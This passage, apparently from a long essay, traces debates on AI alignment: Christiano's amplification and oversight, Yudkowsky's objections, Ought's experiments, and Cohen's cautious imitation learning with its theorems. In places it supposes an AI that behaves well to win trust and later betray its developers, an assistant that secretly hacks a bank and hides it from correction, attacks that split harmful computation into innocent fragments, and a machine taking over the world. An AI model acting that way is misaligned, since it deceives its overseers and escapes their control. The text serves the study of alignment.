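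Christiano thought informed oversight and worst-case reliability were both hard problems but saw no reason yet to be very pessimistic about either. Rohin Shah, who summarised the exchange for his newsletter, was somewhat optimistic about informed oversight if researchers had strong interpretability tools. He was much less optimistic if it also needed techniques such as verification, which he thought unlikely to scale that far. The Shusaku argument doesn't count against this plan, because the plan doesn't require a convincing imitation of Shusaku. But it does require an overseer that is more capable than the model and already trustworthy.

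### A small gap between overseer and model

Amplification is supposed to supply that overseer, since a person working with many copies of the current model should be smarter than the next model. In the comments on *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, Christiano argued that even if amplification failed, developers could still use an overseer only slightly less capable than the model, because they can build a fairly intelligent machine first, then a lesser superintelligence, before anyone builds an extreme one. He thought Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares tended to assume a huge gap between the overseer and the model, which seemed unreasonable to him.

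Natural selection favoured humans who spread their genes, but it produced people who want many other things. Yudkowsky expected training to go wrong in a similar way. Christiano replied that evolution had made no effort to prevent this, whereas a breeder who wanted docile animals would watch for signs of trouble and test them in difficult situations. Christiano thought there was a reasonable chance that people could already breed docile superhumans with basic methods. In the 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he said he would like to create something slightly smarter than humans, which could then help him breed a friendly successor slightly smarter than itself.

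In a comment on *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, Yudkowsky objected that this process has no safe starting point. He argued that a person with an IQ of 100 could not build an aligned person with an IQ of 140, even in a thousand years, so the first machine in the series would already have to be smart and dangerous. He also expected ordinary training to leave "weird squiggles", his term for strange responses to inputs that look normal, such as an image classifier's errors on slightly altered pictures. He didn't think any realistic amount of computing power would remove them. An overseer with squiggles would train its successor, and powerful optimisation would find the inputs that exploit them. This strengthens his case against inexact copies, because a defect too rare to matter in ordinary use can matter a great deal if something is searching for it.

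Christiano answered that the methods didn't have to work on the first try, because developers could experiment on weaker systems whose failures would do little harm. He compared alignment to writing a cryptography library. The library takes a lot of work to get right, but after that, people can defend against faster computers by increasing a setting. He put the chance that alignment would scale like this at more than one in three, and thought Yudkowsky put it below one in ten.

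If AI improves gradually, the gap between overseer and model can stay small, but a slight loss of trustworthiness at every step could still add up. Christiano told AI Impacts that MIRI seemed to expect things to go wrong gradually over the generations, whereas he found it plausible that smarter and smarter overseers would prevent this. He said that this was central to some very different intuitions, and that he didn't understand where the difference came from. He said it would count as evidence against his view if an AI behaved nicely to win its developers' trust so that it could betray them later, despite modest efforts to prevent this.

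## 2018 to 2026: Whether many limited workers can solve what none of them understands

Christiano's plan needs an overseer smarter than the model it judges, and he hoped to get one by having many copies work together. Yudkowsky's other main objection was to this step, and it would apply even if every copy were perfect. He asked how a group could come to understand something that none of its members understands, and why, if it did, the members' decency would have any effect on the group's actions.

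### The Chinese Room Bureaucracy

The philosopher John Searle imagined a man who speaks no Chinese sitting in a room with a book of rules. People outside pass him questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to copy out symbols that form sensible answers. Searle argued that the man still doesn't understand Chinese, and that a computer following such rules doesn't either. In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky used the story to argue that even if the room as a whole does understand Chinese, the man has no control over what it says, so a dinner order from the room wouldn't reflect his tastes.

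Yudkowsky had asked Christiano what an amplified system would look like before training compressed it into a fast model. Christiano described people who live for one day and pass around one another's phone numbers without knowing the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", a name Christiano seemed to find amusing but perhaps not inappropriate.

Yudkowsky inferred that an agent's good intentions govern only what the agent understands. An honest clerk won't forge a signature, because he can see that it is a forgery. But if a thousand clerks each add up two numbers, and a printer turns the sums into the signature, no clerk can see a reason to refuse. Yudkowsky thought that letting the clerks break the rules at their own discretion wouldn't help, because they wouldn't know when breaking them would prevent harm.

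*Paul’s research agenda FAQ* gives a more ordinary example. Someone wants to increase YouTube's revenue, and one group of assistants proposes increasing the number of views. Another group takes on this task without knowing its purpose, and counts every view three times. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* makes a similar point about side effects. An assistant driving a virtuous person to an important meeting finds a pigeon in the road. Whether it may run over the pigeon depends on whether the bird is one of thousands in a city or the last male passenger pigeon. Giving every worker the full context would defeat the purpose of dividing up the work. Writing every possible trade-off into every task would be about as hard as building a trustworthy AI.

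Human organisations do work that no employee could do alone, and they usually go only moderately wrong. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay suggested that they don't go further wrong because executives understand the whole fairly well and small teams can't do much damage. But an executive depends on other people's summaries. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* compares the person at the top of an amplified system to a king with all-seeing ministers, who could push him into any decision through the phrasing of their reports, even if every sentence were true. The king's overview offers less protection as the gap between his understanding and his ministers' grows.

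### Inventing an algorithm without calculus

Christiano had challenged Yudkowsky to name something an amplified system couldn't do. Yudkowsky chose the invention of Hessian-free optimisation, a method for training neural networks.

Training a network means adjusting its weights to reduce its error. One can picture the error as the height of a landscape, with the weights as coordinates. The simplest methods measure the slope and take a step downhill. A better method also takes account of the curvature, which is how quickly the slope changes, because a long step is safe on an even slope and may overshoot in a narrow valley. Mathematicians call the full table of curvatures the Hessian. For a network with a million weights, it has a trillion entries, too many to be practical. Hessian-free optimisation avoids writing out the table. If g(w) is the slope at the current weights w, H is the Hessian,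 and v is a direction in which one might step, then for a small number ε

H·v ≈ ( g(w + εv) − g(w) ) / ε

Two measurements of the slope, a million numbers each, therefore give the curvature in the direction that matters.

Yudkowsky's workers are intelligent, but they start out knowing only arithmetic. They can understand algebra by the end of the day, when their time runs out. He asked how such workers could invent Hessian-free optimisation without simply operating a machine that runs someone else's AI program. He admitted that the example was slightly out of date, since nobody used the method any more, but he had picked it because it has no simple metaphor. A teacher can explain a second derivative by talking about acceleration, but Yudkowsky knew of no comparison that would convey Hessian-free optimisation well enough for an engineer to use it. Even if such a comparison existed, he thought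 a person who didn't understand calculus would be very unlikely to think of it.

Any of the workers could do the subtraction in the formula, but somebody has to think of doing it and know why the result is useful. Christiano's relativity textbook raises the same difficulty, but Yudkowsky was asking about trust as well as ability. If the workers succeed by moving symbols according to rules, each of them has the role of what he called an immortal dog trained to operate a Turing machine, and the dog's goodness doesn't affect what the machine computes.

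Yudkowsky would have worried less about a civilisation of long-lived Christianos, which he believed could do nice things. But Christiano's training method needed many recorded examples of people working, and nobody could collect enough month-long ones. Yudkowsky also understood that the first agents would be less capable than an average person. He wasn't sure that a system of people with an IQ of 90 who each live for one day would ever invent fire or the wheel.

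### Christiano's reply

Christiano agreed in a later discussion that a "giant organization made of aligned agents can be unaligned". He argued that misalignment results from specific optimisation pressures rather than appearing by itself. He wanted to build weak agents without such pressures, combine them in ways that made them more capable without introducing new pressures, and repeat the process.

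Two hypothetical offices are staffed by honest people. In one, a hundred clerks each add up a column of figures, and a manager adds the totals. In the other, a hundred clerks each propose a change to an advertisement, the manager keeps whichever version sells best, and they repeat this ten thousand times. Nobody in the first office understands the accounts as a whole, but nothing in the procedure pushes the total towards a harmful result. The second office may end up with an advertisement that deceives people in a way no clerk intended or noticed, because the procedure selects for sales.

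Christiano hoped that work like the first office's would be enough. He accepted that honest workers could carry out harmful optimisation, and said that amplification would fail if it required them to do so. As an example, Yudkowsky suggested that a system with enough workers might run something like artificial evolution, selecting for whatever the workers approved of. He expected the result to manipulate the workers into approving, since people with an IQ of 90 "are not secure systems".

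Somebody therefore has to recognise which requests start a dangerous search, and that can depend on the wording. In the comments on Wei Dai's *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Christiano advised against asking an assistant just for the fastest way to make the user some toast, because the assistant would then consider only speed. He recommended asking for the fastest way together with its advantages and drawbacks. Similarly, he objected to asking "what behavior is best according to values V?", where V is the system's current guess about what the user values. He preferred asking what to do given that V is only a guess, because the answer may be to check with the user. He said he didn't know exactly how a person should work to keep every such step safe.

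One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay took Christiano to mean that a worker's good intentions guarantee only that the worker won't sabotage the system, and that the rest comes from thinking carefully in advance about how workers should act. If that reading is right, Yudkowsky is largely correct that the workers' characters don't determine what the system does. The system's safety then depends on whoever writes the instructions, and an exact copy of a good person contributes mainly honesty and some common sense.

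Christiano said the remaining dispute was about whether cognitive work can be broken up, and suggested settling it with experiments. Inventing a new algorithm was far beyond the machine learning of 2018, so he wanted simpler tasks on which he and Yudkowsky made different predictions.

### A week or ten minutes

In the comments on *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, a reader tried to state the problem without calculus. The reader's example was working out how to copy a human mind into a computer and run it 10,000 times faster. The reader thought this would take a competent scientist at least a year of general reasoning, with new knowledge building on old. If many short-lived workers did it instead, they would be "human transistors", the switches in a computer whose program none of them understood. Since nobody knows how to make such a program safe, the workers would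 have to either refuse the task or take the risk.

Christiano asked a reader whether 100,000 scientists working for a week each, one after another, really couldn't match one scientist working for a year. The reader conceded that they probably could, but was much more doubtful about a trillion scientists working for ten minutes each, and didn't think ten million of them could match one scientist working for a week. In both cases, the ten-minute workers have about ten thousand times as much total thinking time as those working for a week.

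A newcomer has to learn what the previous workers found before adding to it, and the reader thought this might take a day or two. If it takes two days, a scientist with a week has five days left for new work, and 73 such scientists can do roughly what one does in a year. A scientist with ten minutes can't finish learning the earlier work, and adding more such scientists doesn't change that. The only alternative is for each worker to learn a small part of what is known, so that only the group holds all of it.

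Christiano thought it might be acceptable for no single worker to understand the whole. For example, a theory could say that the world is the only thing that satisfies both condition A and condition B. If one person knows A and another knows B, somebody who wants to know whether the theory allows a certain event can ask them both. He asked for an example of something that people can do when knowledge is in one head but can't do when it is spread across many. He argued that workers can easily divide anything written down formally. In his view, a mathematician's intuition for calculus is mainly a much faster way to reach conclusions than formal steps, and amplification allows for slow work.

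Another commenter thought many problems involve too much information for the workers to pass around. In a board game, different workers could examine different lines of play and report back. But what one worker learns about a weak pawn may matter to all the others, who never hear about it. Christiano answered that a worker could have the other line examined again in full whenever it was relevant. This is extremely wasteful, but with distillation nobody has to run the full tree. The commenter also complained that the scheme only moved the alignment problem into the strategy for combining the pieces, where it looked just as hard.

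Christiano himself pointed out a gap in the reply about formal knowledge. People who test a theory by manipulating symbols and observing that it predicts well may not know how it makes its predictions, and it could contain an optimiser with aims of its own. He thought workers could defend against this by examining the theory for signs of an optimiser, provided they could also break the examination into parts.

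### Insight and search

People often solve a problem by thinking about it for days until an answer suddenly occurs to them. They can't say how they found it, so they can't break the process into steps for others. A commenter on Christiano's post *Prize for probable problems*, which invited criticism of his approach, asked how an amplified system could do without such insight.

One answer is to replace understanding with search. If the solution is a string of twenty zeros and ones, workers can try all 1,048,576 strings. Each extra digit doubles the work, so this soon becomes impossible. Another commenter proposed using the training cycle to reduce the work. Workers first search short strings exhaustively, and a model learns to find those solutions quickly. For longer strings, the model estimates how likely a solution is to start with 0 or with 1, and workers search the more likely half first,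 then do the same for the next digit. The model doesn't have to explain its estimates. This works only if such estimates capture what the model has learned, and in the worst case the search takes as long as trying every string.

Christiano thought the question of ability was fairly clear, because AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, handles a huge search tree in the same way. The harder question was how to do this "without introducing malign optimization". Suppose workers generate a million candidate proofs, of which one is correct, and the checker wrongly accepts one bad proof in 100,000. It will then accept about ten bad proofs along with the good one. A mathematician who thinks of five candidates and uses the same checker will accept a bad one about once in 20,000 problems. The larger search finds more of the same checker's mistakes, and if it also learns from what the checker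 accepts, it will find them increasingly often.

A commenter suggested that human creativity is usually harmless because habit guides people towards familiar kinds of solution and they can't search very far. Exhaustive search removes both limits. Christiano responded by proposing to make the checker much larger than the search, with a whole tree of workers examining each candidate. He was most interested in whether workers could do that checking in small, safe pieces. He hoped that checking would always require easier searches than the original problem did, so that each level could rely on the one below.

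### Learning to be corrigible in small pieces

In March 2018, *Prize for probable problems* offered $10,000 for the best evidence that Christiano's approach was doomed. Half the money went to the cryptographer Wei Dai (2018) for *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* and the discussion around it. The post is about a conflict between safety and understanding.

A long message can corrupt the person who reads it, whether through a dangerously persuasive argument or something stranger that makes a copy of the person behave erratically. Christiano's idea for security amplification was to break tasks into pieces so small that no worker ever receives such a message. He accepted that this would replace the original human with an "impoverished overseer" who could respond only to the billion most common queries. Thirty yes-or-no answers have more than a billion possible combinations, so such an overseer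 learns very little about any one case.

Translators know far more about language than they can explain. They can use that knowledge only when they read whole sentences in context, so it is lost if each worker sees only two words. Christiano knew this and was prepared to lose some abilities. Wei Dai argued that corrigibility would be lost in the same way.

To be helpful and keep the user in control, an assistant has to work out what the user means and values, and weigh the request against those values. People do this using a lifetime of experience that they can't put into words. A worker who sees only fragments can't apply that experience, and will interpret ambiguous requests too literally without noticing the ambiguity. An amplified system might later learn these things from people outside it. But that leads to the same dilemma, because long exchanges might corrupt the people it learns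 from, and short ones wouldn't convey enough.

Christiano replied by separating mistakes from resistance to correction. Wei Dai's example was an assistant that, when asked to make some money, secretly hacks into a bank because it doesn't know that its user would object. Christiano called this a failure of competence, which he expected developers could probably avoid. The assistant would be incorrigible if it hid the hacking because it knew that the user would otherwise correct it. He thought it more plausible to rule out such behaviour, because the assistant has to actively prevent correction, whereas it can make a mistake by not knowing enough.

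A commenter suggested that workers with little time could still detect ambiguity if AI researchers first spent a long time working out how to train them. Wei Dai objected that workers who follow such training step by step are human transistors again, and asked why the researchers shouldn't write the procedure as a program instead. Christiano saw two advantages in using people. They can do much more than a hand-written program, even with short messages. More importantly, the researchers' procedure might be far too slow to run directly, and repeated amplification and training could turn it into something fast.

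Wei Dai later wrote that he had seriously misunderstood what Christiano meant by corrigibility because he had assumed it required a nearly human ability to understand the user. Christiano considered the post a reasonable response to what he had published, and a "reasonable but not decisive objection" to his current ideas. Christiano's narrower definition makes corrigibility easier to preserve when work is split into small pieces, but it also makes corrigibility less useful, since an assistant can be fully corrigible in this sense and still do serious harm because it doesn't understand what it has been told.

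### Harmless messages that add up to a program

A further $3,000 went to a commenter called eric_langlois, who argued that small messages might not even provide security. Workers who can pass notes and pointers can carry out any computation. Useful systems tend to acquire this ability even if their designers don't intend it. For example, programmers can write any program for common processors using only the instruction that moves data.

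Attackers already exploit something similar in return-oriented programming. They make the computer jump between fragments of the existing program in an order that does what they want, without inserting any new code. In an amplified system, an attacker might write a question whose ordinary-looking parts lead the workers through a harmful computation, even though each worker would receive a harmless request and answer it honestly.

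William Saunders, another researcher in these discussions, added that short messages make the problem worse if developers accept that such inputs exist and rely on noticing them. A worker who sees only one fragment is less likely to recognise the attack, so the system as a whole becomes less secure even though each worker becomes more secure. This is Yudkowsky's point about the forged signature, except that here an enemy chooses how to divide the work.

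The two prize-winning arguments show that developers lose something by making the pieces smaller, though neither proves that every division of labour fails. A worker with a week to work and the full context can judge whether a task is good, but a clever message can also corrupt that worker. Limiting the worker to a few words makes corruption hard but leaves almost nothing to judge.

### Programming in relay

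In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, one participant thought there was a good chance that people could learn to break up a task like inventing Hessian-free optimisation without becoming human transistors, and hoped to see good demonstrations within one or two years. Two years later, another reader asked about the demonstrations. The participant replied that they had not appeared, and that work on somewhat easier questions was making reasonable progress, but "much slower than I had hoped".

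Ought, the research organisation that had reviewed amplification schemes, did much of the early testing. In its December progress update, Ought (2018) described two web applications for experiments with people. Mosaic made participants divide a question into a tree of smaller questions. Relay imposed no such structure, so that the researchers could see what strategies people came up with.

Relay used problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing programs. In one simple example, the player must count the ways to write one hundred as a sum of at least two positive integers. Each player had ten minutes, then handed a shared document and the code to someone who had not worked on the problem before. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes.

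Between September and November 2018, 103 programmers started 40 problems and solved four. They worked in ten-minute turns for a total of 48 hours, or about seven turns per problem. Only 25 of the problems had more than five programmers. The longest chain had 41 programmers and failed, probably because of a mistake in a single line of code that none of the later programmers found. In another attempt, the final answer was wrong by only one part in a hundred million.

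One player later described opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and needing the full ten minutes to read it, which left no time for new work. The same player made the most progress when somebody had left a specific task that didn't require understanding the puzzle, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. But an earlier player had to understand the puzzle well enough to see that it needed a prime test.

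The low success rate is weaker evidence than it seems. An average of 72 minutes per problem is within the range a single player would have needed, so many chains stopped before they had used more time than one slow programmer. The players had little practice at writing for successors, and Ought didn't run a controlled comparison with people working alone. The players could also all see the original problem, so none of them was in the position of Yudkowsky's clerk. They were programmers who already knew the mathematics they needed or could look it up. The experiment limited their time but not their knowledge, whereas Yudkowsky's workers lack both time and knowledge.

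### Judging an argument one step at a time

By 2019, Ought had mostly switched from having people solve problems in pieces to having them evaluate experts' work in pieces. *Factored Cognition*, an index of Ought's projects, lists a June 2019 presentation on the difficulty of delegating open-ended questions to experts. Around then, more than sixty participants were working a total of over 150 hours a week on the experiments. The change suits Christiano's plan, in which an overseer has to judge a model's answer but not produce it.

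In January 2020, Ought reported an experiment in which researchers wrote short, structured arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. Each participant saw one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps, and judged whether it was plausible. At depth 0, with no argument below the claim, participants did no better than chance at telling true claims from false ones. With one or two levels of argument, they did better than chance across a range of settings. Ought concluded that the method could identify some invalid arguments by finding an implausible step, but warned that the analysis was exploratory and had methodological limitations.

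An overseer needs judges who do much better than chance. Suppose an argument has seven steps, each checked by a different judge, and each judge rejects half of all bad steps and 5% of good ones. A sound argument passes all seven judges about 70% of the time, because any of them may reject a good step by mistake. An argument with one bad step passes about 37% of the time. Asking several people about each step would help if their mistakes were independent, but not if the step misleads everyone who sees it without the review.

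The experiment also depends on false arguments having a step that looks wrong by itself. In a film review, "not bad" in one paragraph and a sarcastic ending in another may change the meaning of the whole review, but a participant who sees only one quotation can't tell. Honest writers would try to include the missing context in the step, but participants can't rely on this because dishonest writers would leave it out.

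Ought could have produced failures by setting harder tasks, such as the most difficult exercises in a textbook that participants had not read, but those failures would not have settled the matter either. Its staff had long discussed much larger trees, in which software would reuse or generate common ways of breaking up a question. Small groups can provide evidence that decomposition works, but their failures don't show that a tree a million times larger would fail. Christiano's hypothesis is therefore difficult to refute with any affordable experiment.

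### Language models as workers

Language models make large trees practical. EleutherAI, a group that researches and publishes language models, tested OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 on arithmetic with nested brackets. The model either gave the answer at once or worked through the expression in several steps.

| Levels of nesting | Correct in several steps | Correct at once | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.35% | 15.40% | 4.3 |
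| 2 | 39.45% | 4.40% | 9.0 |
| 3 | 17.20% | 1.60% | 10.8 |

Splitting the problem helped at every depth, and relatively more on the harder expressions. But accuracy still fell from two thirds to about one sixth, because one wrong step makes the final answer wrong. EleutherAI called this a major problem for the whole approach.

Later work showed that it isn't always fatal. In the 2025 experiment with the Towers of Hanoi, voting kept more than a million steps free of errors. This is the clearest success so far for workers who see almost nothing of the whole, and a good example of human transistors, with language models in place of the humans. If the researchers had supplied a harmful strategy in equally innocent-looking steps, the copies would have had no way to tell that it was harmful.

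Such results support the claim that large numbers of limited workers can be reliable, which many people doubted in 2018. They don't show that workers with good intentions will produce a harmless result, because the arithmetic and Towers of Hanoi tasks have no harmful version. To test that, researchers would have to divide up a task whose harm is visible only in the whole and measure how often the workers notice it.

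They also do not answer Yudkowsky's question about workers who know too little. Current language models have been trained on many calculus textbooks and on descriptions of Hessian-free optimisation. If several copies of one divide up a piece of research, each can understand the mathematics and could probably follow the overall plan if shown it, so only the labour is divided. A fair test would use models trained without any calculus, give each of them a short time, and see whether together they could develop it. The 2018 experiments by Christiano and colleagues on algorithmic puzzles did start with a model that knew nothing, but a hand-written program supplied the method for breaking up each question.

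Developers who have capable workers may not need to solve that problem. If every worker understands the task and its purpose, then under Yudkowsky's principle each worker's good intentions can govern what it does, and developers don't have to produce understanding by combining workers who lack it. But such workers are themselves powerful systems, and the argument for trusting the group depends on each one having the intentions of the person it imitates.

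## 2019 to 2024: What an imperfect imitation costs and what can be proved about it

Christiano's approach needed good copies of people and a special method for combining them. In 2019, Michael Cohen suggested that fast, numerous copies of ordinary people might be enough if they worked together as people do. In *Just Imitate Humans?*, he asked whether developers could stop looking for a better objective, imitate people as well as possible, and use the imitations to prevent anyone from building a more dangerous machine.

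To collect data, he would put a group of people in a house with a computer, show them pictures, videos and sound recordings, and record everything they typed. He wanted "happy humans who earnestly try to follow instructions". A machine would work out which policy had most probably produced the typing. Once the developers were satisfied with that policy, they would freeze it, and many copies would be cheap to run.

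Cohen preferred this to HCH partly because HCH has a fixed tree, whereas intelligent copies in a flexible management hierarchy could move computing power to where it was needed and change how they communicated. He also objected that if the real person always acts as the manager during HCH's training, nobody records how to do the smaller jobs, such as making a good spreadsheet for a manager.

He was less sure how many copies the plan needed. He was fairly confident that seven billion would be enough, which would allow one copy to watch each person on Earth. He thought a thousand might do, or even ten if they could earn the money to run more.

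### Which machine comes first

Wei Dai doubted that anyone could build the imitations in time. Only a small fraction of machines with human-level intelligence behave enough like a given household to be as safe as that household. He expected building one of these to take more computing power and research than building other human-level machines, and to require expensive recordings of the people being imitated.

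Cohen thought a reward-seeking machine and an imitator of humans were about equally hard to build. The reward-seeker has to model the world, including the people in it, and the imitator has to model people, whose behaviour depends on how they understand the world. The reward-seeker must also plan, which takes further computation.

Wei Dai replied that developers would use a crude training process to produce a smart learner, which could then learn about people efficiently. With imitation, he argued, the crude process itself would have to produce an accurate imitation of people, which is a small target. Cohen objected that this compared an untrained general intelligence with a predictor already trained on people. He said the crude process could just as well produce a smart general predictor, which would then learn about the people it had to imitate. Cohen seems right on this point, since either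 machine can learn about people after it has become a good learner.

Wei Dai made a better argument that imitation wastes effort. A reinforcement learner models people only as closely as its task requires, but an imitator has to reproduce irrelevant quirks, such as a slip someone makes when a picture brings back a memory, because nobody knows which parts of a mind can safely be simplified. He suggested that this was why reinforcement learners had reached human level in multiplayer video games before imitators did.

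Cohen answered that those programs can take a shortcut by assuming that their opponents play more or less as they do. He also thought an imitator needed to predict people only in situations they would face. If someone asks the household whether a video shows anything suspicious, the imitator doesn't have to work out how the household would run a spy agency. A planner, by contrast, has to consider many situations that it could bring about but never does. Cohen expected that if an imitator had to leave something out, it would mostly leave out quirks, because the task determines most of what people do.

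Cohen and Wei Dai came closest to a crux on the question of how well a machine must understand people to overpower them. Cohen granted that chess needs no model of people and that driving needs only a coarse one, but he thought a machine that wanted to take over the world would have to predict how people would respond to its plans and what would make them suspicious. Wei Dai thought it might manage to kill everyone with a much poorer model. Such a machine would need to know almost nothing about human values except that people would oppose it, whereas a safe imitator has to get those values right.

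Cohen didn't think the imitator had to copy people exactly. Complete indifference to human life would be an extreme error in a model of a person, and he expected a decent imitator to make only small or moderate errors. The operators would also control what the copies saw and could reward them for doing their jobs. This repeats Christiano's crater argument and has the same weakness if something inside the machine chooses where the errors occur. Cohen set that possibility aside here, though David Krueger had argued in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* that a good imitator of people probably contains a planner of its own.

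Wei Dai also pointed out that a careless team could build a reward-seeker for jobs that don't involve understanding people and use the money it made to buy more computers. Cohen called this a good point. It is probably the most serious objection to Cohen's plan, because it holds even if imitation is no harder than taking over the world. But Wei Dai was pessimistic about every approach to AI safety, and he thought this one was no worse than most and worth including among several.

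### Drift

A machine can imitate each step well and still end up somewhere the person would never have gone. Suppose it departs from the person once in 1,000 steps. The chance that it gets through 1,000 steps without a departure is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Many of an imitator's departures from what the human would do don't matter, such as a different word in a letter. But a system imitating a careful driver might drift towards the edge of the road. The recordings it learned from all show the car in the middle of the lane, so they contain no examples of the driver recovering from the edge. The system is then more likely to make a second mistake, which takes it even further from the situations in the recordings.

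In the worst case, the imitator never recovers from a mistake, and every later step is wrong. With the same error rate, about 368 of the 1,000 steps would then be wrong on average, compared with one if it recovered immediately. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen and colleagues cite a 2010 result by Ross and Bagnell that covers both cases. If the imitator's error rate is ε in the situations the person encounters, its total error over T steps can grow as T²ε. A cleverer training method reduces this to Tε if the imitator can more or less recover from its mistakes.

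Another remedy is to keep the imitator in situations where it has plenty of data. In *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning*, Brantley, Sun and Henaff (2020) trained several policies on the same demonstrations, then trained the imitator to copy the expert and avoid situations in which those policies disagreed, since disagreement suggests that the demonstrations don't cover the situation. They proved that the resulting loss grows only in proportion to the length of the task, multiplied by a coefficient.

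Such results assume that the imitator can start again. A driving program can practise in a simulator or get a new car after each crash, but an imitator of a sales representative can't restart its relationship with a client. Cohen's imitator, which would police the world, couldn't start again either.

Drift also weakens the hope that a copy could think for a very long time. In a 2021 discussion, one participant imagined training a model on the answers of Bob, a smart man whom everyone trusts, and running it a million times faster than Bob thinks. The copy would then have a million years to find a way out of the danger from AI. Yudkowsky objected, much as he had in 2018, that the world would end many years before developers had a good enough copy, and that imperfect copies doing vast amounts of work would kill everyone. He added that sufficiently complicated uses would eventually break even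 a faithful copy, though he expected such schemes to fail long before that.

If Bob gives one answer a day, he gives 365 million answers in a million years. To have an even chance of never departing from Bob in that time, the copy could depart on average only about once in 500 million answers. Not every departure would be a disaster, since Bob would still be Bob if he phrased a few answers differently. But developers could record him for only a few years, and nobody knows what he would be like after 300,000 years. So the objection is strong against treating a model of a man's answers as the man himself thinking for a million years, but weaker against short tasks that each start afresh. Christiano's workers, who live for a day, mostly avoid this kind of drift, though their errors can spread through the tree.

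### Asking when the models disagree

In the 2019 discussion, Cohen suggested that the imitator hand over to real people whenever it expected to learn a lot from their next action. He called this design HSIFAUH, for "Humans Stepping In For An Uncertain HSIFAUH".

Wei Dai noticed that the people who step in wouldn't have seen what the much faster imitator had been doing. They would have to read its recent actions and notes, and the imitator would learn to do the same. Even a perfect imitation would resemble a person with amnesia. Cohen agreed, but said that a single action could be a large piece of a program. The imitator would be in much the same position as the programmers in Ought's relay experiment, who solved few of their problems.

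In 2021, Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda published a different rule for handing over, along with a proof of how it would behave. Their imitator works as follows:

1. It starts with a list of possible models of the person and gives each a weight for how plausible it is.
2. Whenever the person acts, it multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to that action, then rescales the weights so that they add up to one.
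3. It takes a model seriously if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all the heavier ones. α is a small number that the developers choose.
4. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any of the serious models gives to it.
5. It chooses an action with these lowest probabilities. They usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability it asks the person to choose.

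Suppose three models pass the test in step 3, and there are two possible actions.

| | First action | Second action | Ask the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.6 | 0.4 | |
| Model B | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Model C | 0.4 | 0.6 | |
| Imitator | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

If all three models agreed, the imitator would never ask. If they disagreed completely, it would always ask.

The imitator is cautious because it takes the lowest probability. If the true model of the person is among the serious ones, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. If the person would never wipe the database, the true model gives that action a probability of zero, so the imitator never chooses it, whatever the other models predict.

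This would also defeat the dishonest predictor that Yudkowsky thought would take 14 million tests to expose. The imitator would never send the fake messages, and developers wouldn't have to find the predictor. The predictor's slight disagreement with the true model would only make the imitator ask the person about one in every million messages the predictor tried to corrupt.

To illustrate the method, Cohen and colleagues simulated a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients. Each recommendation states whether the restaurant should have each of four features, such as a Michelin star. A client wants each feature with a fixed probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and leaves if the evidence that the recommendations use the wrong probabilities reaches 100 to 1. There are 531,441 possible models of the agent. Over about 12,300 recommendations, the imitator consulted the agent an average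 of about 487 times, or 4%, and no client left in any of 20 runs.

### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem takes any event that would be unlikely if the person acted the whole time and puts an upper limit on its probability when the imitator acts instead. That limit approaches zero as the event's probability for the person approaches zero. Cohen announced the result on the AI Alignment Forum in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021). The title is ambitious, since inner alignment is the problem of ensuring that a trained model pursues the goal its developers trained it for.

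The example with three models shows why there is a limit. Suppose Model A is the true one. When the imitator asks, the person chooses the second action 40% of the time, so the overall probability of that action is

0.4 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.48

This is 1.2 times the person's own probability of 0.4. If the imitator asks with probability q, any action is at most 1 + q times as likely as it was for the person. These factors multiply over many steps, so ten steps with a factor of 1.2 give a factor of 6.2. Rare events therefore stay rare only if the imitator gradually stops asking.

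A second theorem shows that the imitator asks less and less frequently, though it may still ask infinitely often. This matters because an imitator that always asked would be perfectly faithful but useless. The theorem states that the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking, taken over all steps, has a finite expected value. If the imitator always asked with probability 0.2, each step would add 0.008 and the sum would grow without limit.

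The guarantee is extremely weak. Suppose there are two actions, the true model starts with a weight of 1%, and the developers choose α so that the true model has at least a 99% chance of always staying among the serious ones. For a run of 1,000 steps, the formula gives a limit below 100% only for events that would have a probability of less than one in a number with seven million digits if the person were acting. The simulated travel agent suggests that the method can work far better. The theorem is useful mainly as proof that cautious imitation is possible in a world that never restarts, which nobody had shown before.

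The theorem also depends on demanding assumptions. The list must include an exact model of the person. Cohen and colleagues admit that this is often infeasible, because a computer model of a person will always differ from the person. They think it plausible that an imitator would still avoid disasters if the best model on the list did, but they don't prove this.

The developers must also choose α well below the true model's starting weight, which they don't know. One natural choice is to halve a model's starting weight for every extra bit in its program. A program of 1,000 bits, about as long as two short sentences, would then start with a weight of about one in 10³⁰¹. Any program that described a person would be far longer. Because the limit on asking grows with the fourth power of one over this weight, the imitator could ask almost constantly for longer than the universe has existed and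 still be within the theorem's limit.

Training on recordings beforehand could help. If every observation ruled out half of the wrong models, 1,000 observations would make up for the 1,000 bits. But if one wrong model stops matching the person on the first day, another on the second, and so on, each observation rules out only one. A model that behaved well for years and then attacked would be one of these.

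Finally, the world must respond to an action in the same way whether the person or the imitator chose it. This is false if, for example, a fraudster knows he is dealing with a machine. Someone must also be available to answer the imitator's questions, which limits the speed that made imitation attractive. An imitator that works 1,000 times as fast as the person and asks a question once every 1,000 steps spends half its time waiting.

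One reader of the announcement objected that even a perfect solution wouldn't let the imitator do much better than the person it imitates. Most developers want machines that do much better than people, and they usually get them by training an imitator further on rewards.

### Rewarding an imitator

The usual safeguard is to subtract a penalty from the reward, proportional to the KL divergence from the new policy to the imitator. If π₀ is the imitator, R(y) the reward for an output y, and β the strength of the penalty, the best policy is

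π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · e^(R(y)/β)

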